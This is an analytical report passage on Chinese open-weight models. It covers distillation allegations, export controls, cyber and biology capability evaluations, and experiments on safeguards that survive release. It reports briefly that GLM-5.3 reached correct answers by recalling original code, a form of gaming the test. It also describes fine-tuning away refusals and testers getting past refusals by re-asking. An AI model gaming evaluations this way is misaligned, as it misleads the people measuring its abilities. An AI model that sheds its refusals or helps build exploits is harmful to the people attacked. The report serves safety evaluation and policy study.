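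However, the money a company has raised is a poor measure of its engineering skill, partly because staff in China cost less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. It also predicts that laboratories with little compute will keep up mainly by reproducing other people's innovations, since modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with plenty of compute. But Moonshot developed K3's attention design itself, building on published academic work, and no American company had shown it how to train a model of that size that way.

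### The distillation dispute

Anthropic attributes much of China's progress to distillation. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

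In September, Anthropic made larger accusations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table's September figures for Alibaba and DeepSeek come from Exame, and the one for Moonshot comes from The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
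| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | — |
| Alibaba | — | over 151 million, May to July |

Anthropic also claimed that over ten days Moonshot secretly sent nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as Kimi's, and used the exchanges for training.

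The accused companies have said little. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported on the February accusation. Moonshot declined to comment on the September one, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, while China's Commerce Ministry said such claims had "no factual or legal basis". Moonshot gave its most specific answer in July, after the Trump administration accused it of building K3 with Anthropic's technology. It told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers found evidence for the administration's claim lacking.

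Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account data, and the company has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these laboratories and argues in the same post that their distillation strengthens the case for export controls. Still, its accusations are detailed, and Moonshot's answer about architecture does not rule out training on Claude's outputs.

Lambert accepts that the laboratories distil but doubts that this explains their success. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is a lot for post-training; the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens of such data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

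Lambert's main argument is that training on Claude's answers can introduce a skill a model lacks, but most of the improvement after that has to come from reinforcement learning, where Claude's attempts cannot replace the model's own. Claude's customers receive text without the probabilities behind it, so a developer can use it only as worked examples for the model to imitate. His *How distillation is used today* gives research-level physics as a case where such examples would probably help. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, because a weaker model may learn less well from its answers than from a smaller model's.

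*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that distillation gives reasoning a good start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. K3's design supports this view, since Moonshot could not have learned how to build the model's attention layers from Claude's answers, however many it had.

The September figures weaken the part of Lambert's case that rests on volume. If the exchanges were as long as he assumes, Alibaba's 151 million would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, up to a tenth of what Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3. Lambert also argues that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to K3. But older Claude models came out early enough, and Anthropic's figures for Moonshot cover the months just before K3's release.

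Reports from November are harder to reconcile with his view. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, says that better defences against distillation have helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and have slowed Moonshot, which has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. Blocking distillation should not cause delays if it contributed almost nothing. The reports fit a prediction in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that a cut-off would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories that lack a large technology company's own data.

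On this evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories months of work on particular skills. It may also help explain why they lead among open models in particular. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and a large American company that ignored those terms could expect a lawsuit. Zuckerberg complained in his essay that American developers are at a disadvantage in training data, and Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its own Muse Spark.

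### Chips and the next generation

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 threatens the supply of computing more directly. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. The rule requires an American licence for large rentals of this kind. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators who were already renting out chips have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

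The rule applies above a threshold roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times. A cluster of that size is too small to train a flagship model. At 16-bit precision and 40% of its top speed, it would take about two years to pretrain K3 on 30 trillion tokens.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training computers and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that its usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all access abroad, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for chips in Europe. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but may now have to delay it until 2027. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. These dates are guesses by insiders,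 and the US government will decide on licences case by case, so the delays could be shorter.

Chan told VOA that defences against distillation slow post-training, and therefore the updates between flagships, while a lack of rented chips slows pretraining, which matters most for the next large model. Updates like K3.1 Pro can therefore continue for a while without a large new cluster.

Chinese chips are the obvious replacement, and K3.1 Pro already runs on Huawei's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Huawei chip can do 2 × 10^15 operations a second at four-bit precision, and Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 × 10^15 for running models. Matching one Rubin would take 25 Huawei chips for arithmetic but only about five for reading memory, which Huawei's chip does at 4 terabytes a second and Nvidia's at about 20.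 Training depends mostly on arithmetic, while generating text often depends on how fast the chips read the weights, so Huawei's chips are a better substitute for serving a model than for training one.

Training also needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that it will be clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can do this at a competitive level. He thinks Alibaba and Moonshot depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have already worked with Huawei. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to export controls if the change succeeds.

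### Downloads, tokens and users

Chinese models look dominant or marginal depending on the measure. They account for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing weights, and about three quarters of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, looks at the use of AI services more broadly and finds that American services dominate.

Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for files. A company's servers can add a download each time they restart and fetch the same model, while a host that downloads K3.1 Pro once and serves it to a million people adds only one. The count also favours small models, because many more people can run them. It is a better measure of developers' interest in building with a model than of how much people use the strongest ones.

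OpenRouter counts the text that models process, but only for customers who use it to choose between hosts. Most are developers, who can switch to a cheaper model by changing a line of code. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, seven of them Chinese, and that DeepSeek had just ended Google's 51 weeks in first place by number of requests. But most AI use never passes through OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a single American hosting company, processed over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, more than four times the daily average for OpenRouter's most-used model in mid-November.

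A share of tokens is also different from a share of spending. Suppose Chinese models process three quarters of all tokens at $1 per million, and American models process the rest at $10. Chinese models would then account for only 23% of spending.

The broader figures include people who use ChatGPT or Gemini in an app and never download weights or use OpenRouter. They far outnumber developers, and most have no reason to care whether a model's weights are public. Even developers more often use open models alongside closed ones than instead of them. In a survey of about 1,400 developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach finished products, and developers complained most often about the cost of the computers needed to run them.

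## Tests of dangerous capabilities in open-weight models

Evaluators call a model's ability dangerous if it could help someone cause harm on a large scale, even if it also has good uses. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal break in. Most tests concern cyber attacks or biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, tracks only cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself.

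Cyber attacks get so much attention partly because they are easy to test. A model needs only a computer to carry one out, so testers can let it try on an isolated network and have a program check whether it succeeded. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is much harder to test, but it gets attention because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people, and because advice is part of what a would-be attacker lacks. Someone who wanted a nuclear weapon would mainly lack the material, which no model can supply.

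Developers cannot withdraw published weights, so testers want to know how long after a dangerous ability appears in closed models it appears in open ones. Defenders can use that time to prepare.

### The cyber lag

The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, eight normally require a specialist with more than ten years of experience, and the other 44 are of intermediate difficulty. A model gets five attempts at each task.

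The second kind is the cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must take over by itself. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a planned attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On the range it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

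AISI gives the same range for DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, but that is generous to the model. V4 Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks, but by more than seven months on The Last Ones. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyber attacks even when it was released. AISI gives less weight to cyber ranges because it has only a few, and because a model can get stuck on one either by lacking a security skill or by losing track of a long task.

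CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 in cyber security. An earlier study, summarised in 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, applied METR's time-horizon measure to security tasks. The best closed models had a horizon of 3.2 hours, and the study put GLM-5, GLM-5.2's predecessor, 5.7 months behind them. Closed models were also doubling their horizon every 5.7 months, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as theirs.

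Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranks it first among open-weight models on the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that uses only security benchmarks. GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Tester | Open model | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
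|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | none (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
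| Lee and Barry, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | — | 6 to 7 months |

The last estimate is at the long end of AISI's range, but it covers a different model and different tests, so it is weak evidence that the lag has grown. All of these figures fall within the two-to-eight-month lag that researchers estimate for general ability. AISI warns against applying its result beyond cyber security, and against using it to predict when open models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

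Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts help little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Building exploits

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner does not want. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write an exploit for a flaw it is given. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches, averaged over the flaws. The milestones range from running the faulty part of the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

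When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 did not reach the final milestone for any of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it for 20 on average.

K3.1 Pro does far better in Moonshot's own results, which IT之家 reprinted:

| Test | K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
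|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

GPT-6 Astra, the best closed model, has saturated ExploitBench. ExploitGym, a harder test of the same skill, therefore gives a better measure of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and K3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitGym is twice K3.1 Pro's.

Moonshot left DeepSeek V4.1 Flash out of both rows. On a third security test, which Moonshot built and keeps private, V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. Those scores match 18 and 17 correct answers out of 21, so the two models may be only one task apart. K3.1 Pro, the best open model overall, is therefore not clearly the best at cyber attacks.

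If the government and Moonshot scores are comparable, the post-training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score and removed much of its weakness at exploits.

Anthropic has also tested GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview can. They cite CAISI, which in September called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

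Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model produced working exploits for six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. A user who just opened a malicious page could have lost files and saved passwords. This is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, because the published fixes revealed where the flaws were, but the same situation arises with every update.

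### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs that AISI reported in April 2026. It also solved 73% of the expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. If open models trail by four to seven months, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

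Kimi K3, an open-weight model, finished the range slightly before that window began. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for the model on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later.

| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Finished runs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | — |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 |
| Leading American models, July | 28.5 | up to 7 |

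Ten runs are too few to distinguish one success from three. If K3 and Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur more than half the time. But K3 is clearly behind on the average number of steps, which is more informative because it uses all ten runs. So by July an open model could do what Mythos Preview had done in April, but less reliably.

Reliability matters less to an attacker than to most users. A criminal who tries the same attack on many badly defended companies can still benefit from a model that fails nine times out of ten.

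GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in exploit development at the expected time. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within chance. Anthropic, as a competitor, has a reason to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous, but other testers' scores also put the two models close together. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57% on ExploitBench in July, and Moonshot, which has no reason to favor GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, gives GLM-5.3 54%. By that comparison, K3.1 Pro, at 75%, has passed Mythos Preview.

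GLM-5.3 looks weaker on broader tests. Counting back six to seven months from its August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so the Cyber ECI seems to place GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview. (If Epoch AI counted back from October instead, the date would be March or April.) The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios that each require a long series of dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the company had seen the same kind of progress in closed models since GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

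A fixed lag was a doubtful basis for the prediction anyway, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of earlier models. According to notes on jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI found it about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If open models had followed that trend four to seven months behind, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro achieved their exploit scores much sooner, so open developers have reproduced part of Mythos Preview's jump, at least in the skill that is easiest to train with automatic checks.

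Closed models have since taken over harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over a better-protected range, with no planted attack path, in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, counted from that report, one would match this result between April and July 2027.

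### Effort, defenders and modified copies

All of these scores depend on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to get the best out of a model. agentlab-fun reports that in the study of time horizons on security tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's result rose from 3.1 hours of expert work to 10.5 when it was given up to 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed. Someone with their own copy of an open model can use as many tokens as they can pay for.

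AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It found that a larger budget did not change which closed models they matched. Its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones is therefore more reliable than any statement about what a model can or can't do.

Testing a model without defenders makes it look more dangerous than it is. The Last Ones has no security staff or protective software, and nothing happens when the model's actions would set off an alarm. Zero Energy adds automatic protection but still has no staff monitoring it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that a model could evade a capable security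 team. Many small organisations have no such team, though, so a range without defenders is fairly realistic for them.

Remembering code from training can also inflate a model's score. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had inserted into well-known open-source programs. Help Net Security reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used its memory of the original code. It could find an inserted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this would not reveal a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the scores may be more reliable for comparing open and closed models than for measuring how well either finds flaws.

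The tests also usually run the model without human help, whereas real attackers would work alongside it and correct its mistakes. Anthropic tried this with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, and Kumari reports that the model turned known browser flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40. This is a single case, and there was no comparison to show how long the person would have needed alone.

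The largest omission in these tests of open-weight models is fine-tuning. CAISI tested the models as their developers had trained them and did not try copies modified to remove refusals. In cyber security this probably made little difference, since GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit, and AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Extra training in security skills could matter far more. K3.1 Pro shows what such training can do to an existing model, though few outsiders could afford as much of it as Moonshot. OpenAI tried to measure this kind of risk for gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for harm before release, but most evaluations of open models include nothing similar, so their scores don't account for improvements that users can make after release.

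### Biology

Testers assess the risk that a model could help make a biological weapon by asking the model questions, counting its refusals, or watching people do harmless laboratory work with its help. They use these methods because nobody can safely let a model help make a real weapon to see whether it succeeds.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the best models first matched PhD-holding specialists on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later exceeded them by up to 60%. Open models have very probably passed expert level too, since they trail the best models by months rather than years. In ordinary biology research they are hardly behind. On BioMysteryBench, a set of research problems, Moonshot's table in IT之家 gives K3.1 Pro 80.6%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 80.0% and GLM-5.3 79.6%, while the three closed models score between 78.9% and 81.9%. The test is unrelated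 to weapons, but it requires some of the same knowledge as weapons work.

Public evaluations of open models have mostly tested whether they answer dangerous questions. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in an Anthropic test of whether models give out rare information about biological weapons, but that he did not think it was dangerous yet. In July 2026 CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. It answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models.

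CAISI's test measured whether GLM-5.2 complied with requests and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were accurate, so a confident wrong answer counted the same as a correct one. The results therefore provide some evidence about the model's safeguards but very little about whether it could help anyone cause harm. Even the refusals are of limited interest, because users can remove them from an open-weight model.

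The best evidence on whether language models give practical help with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

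These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the group with models, and six points would have nearly doubled the success rate. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

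The trial suggests that, as of mid-2025, models that scored well on biology questions did not give beginners much practical skill. Laboratory work depends partly on manual skill, and a beginner may not know what to ask. The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who could make better use of good advice.

The trial is also weak evidence about the open models of December 2026. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released while the trial was running, so the result is a reasonable guide to open models up to about April 2026. K3.1 Pro matches closed models from September 2026, which are more than a year newer than those in the trial. The benefit could have grown since then, but the trial can't be used to estimate by how much. Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, so if a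 similar trial of K3.1 Pro began now, stronger open models would probably have replaced K3.1 Pro by the time the results were published.

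## Experiments on safeguards that survive release

Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer control who uses it or for what. Researchers have measured how dangerous a released model could become if someone retrained it for harm, and have tried to build limits into the weights that survive such retraining. Removing dangerous material from the data before training has worked best so far, but the clearest evidence comes from small models.

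### What a developer gives up

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model to help break into a company's network. The provider can stop this at several points:

1. A filter checks the request before it reaches the model.
2. The model refuses, because its developer trained it to.
3. Another filter checks the answer before the customer sees it.
4. Staff who review the logs notice a suspicious pattern and close the account.
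5. If the customer found a way around the safeguards, the provider fixes the weakness for everyone at once.

Customers sometimes get past these safeguards, but the provider can then respond. A downloaded copy keeps only the trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes in its overview of the field that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can remove them by accident.

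The developer can publish a safer version later, but anyone who wants the dangerous one will keep their copy. The Decoder quotes UK AISI's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which measures only the unmodified version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked instead how capable a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss, and whether the modified model would exceed what people could already get from other models.

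OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a model like it from scratch. It then played this attacker by training copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It did not release these copies.

The team compared the retrained gpt-oss models with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of R1), Kimi K2 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained models were less capable than o3, they were presumably below that level too.

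In biology, retraining raised many scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the other three. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had given it extra training in that skill. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than R1-0528. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most of the tests, some other open model already came close to gpt-oss as released.

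In cyber security, retraining gpt-oss hardly helped. Its score on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues estimate that giving the model 367 tries at each professional puzzle would raise the share it solves to 75%. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a program's code in private, but would find them hard to hide on a live network.

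OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it, which contributed to its decision to publish. The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over the other open models, because OpenAI did not retrain them. However, OpenAI used fairly little training material and simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did.

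The result also describes only the situation in August 2025. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 took over one of UK AISI's simulated networks in one of ten runs. Wallace and colleagues warned against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models, because many small additions could still lead to a dangerous level of capability.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. The cut had no clear effect. gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the cut. This is not very surprising, since many documents state the same facts and a model trained on half of them can still learn most of those facts.

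In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford removed far more. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the text and others on a version without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining text passes this stage. A small language model trained to recognise dangerous biology then screens the rest, and the documents it flags are removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms.

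The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Scores on such tests can be misleading. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on this one, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

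The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about the removed topics. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), often much sooner. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

The filtering did not measurably reduce general ability, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on common-sense reasoning, reading and academic questions outside biology. But the team left virology and medical genetics out of its measures of harmless knowledge, because those subjects overlap too much with the removed topics. The filtered models might therefore be less useful to a vaccine researcher in ways the scores don't show.

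Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. On 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but the combination failed when the team both retrained the model and supplied the text.

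O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find such a text could read it themselves, so the model would add little. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a model that can read many papers at once and work out how they fit together. K3.1 Pro can take in about a million tokens.

The researchers do not consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and an attacker who could do that could easily train for longer. Good training text may be harder to obtain than computing power. The text they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and it contains only harmless substitutes for dangerous material.

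The result may not apply to the strongest open models. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a model that reasons well might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues call for tests on larger models.

Filtering training data also seems to keep models from learning dangerous facts but not from behaving harmfully. When two other groups filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. They also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training text, but this did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered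 models' scores.

### Moonshot's removal of cyber data from K3.1 Pro

Cyber security is harder to filter out than biology, because writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as finding and fixing a bug. Moonshot tried limited filtering with K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company removed cyber-related data while keeping general programming skills, because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

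According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from the text used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and from the reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the removal limited what this training added but did not undo anything K3 had learned in pretraining.

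Moonshot measured the effect by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the removal. It tested both on finding and exploiting software flaws, using its private security test, which Metro Libre identifies as xdev-bench-hard. Moonshot's results table, reprinted by IT之家, also gives scores for two other open models. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
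|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal (test version) | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |

If the test has 21 tasks, the removal reduced K3.1 Pro's score by only two tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. No outsider had verified the result when The Indian Express reported it. Some drop is plausible, since a model with less practice at a skill should be worse at it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

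K3.1 Pro was still much better at cyber attacks than K3, if the ExploitBench scores from Moonshot and the government testers are comparable. Its training in general programming probably carried over to cyber attacks.

Attackers can also get around one developer's restraint by downloading another developer's model. DeepSeek had published V4.1 Flash before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and it scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Someone who wanted the best open model for this kind of task could use DeepSeek's and be unaffected by Moonshot's decision. At most, the removal kept the open-weight record on this test from rising by one task.

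Moonshot's stated aim is also easy to meet. Metro Libre reports that the company says K3.1 Pro's cyber ability remains below that of the leading closed models. An open model could meet that standard and still be more useful to attackers than any they could download before.

The published scores don't show how easily someone could train the missing skill back in. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 practice puzzles and barely improved it, which suggests that a small effort might achieve little. But gpt-oss failed mostly because it was bad at long tasks in general, which is much less of a problem for K3.1 Pro.

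### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers accept that a model will contain dangerous knowledge and try to make its safeguards hard to remove. In one common approach, the training software repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. Ideally, people could still fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes but not for harm.

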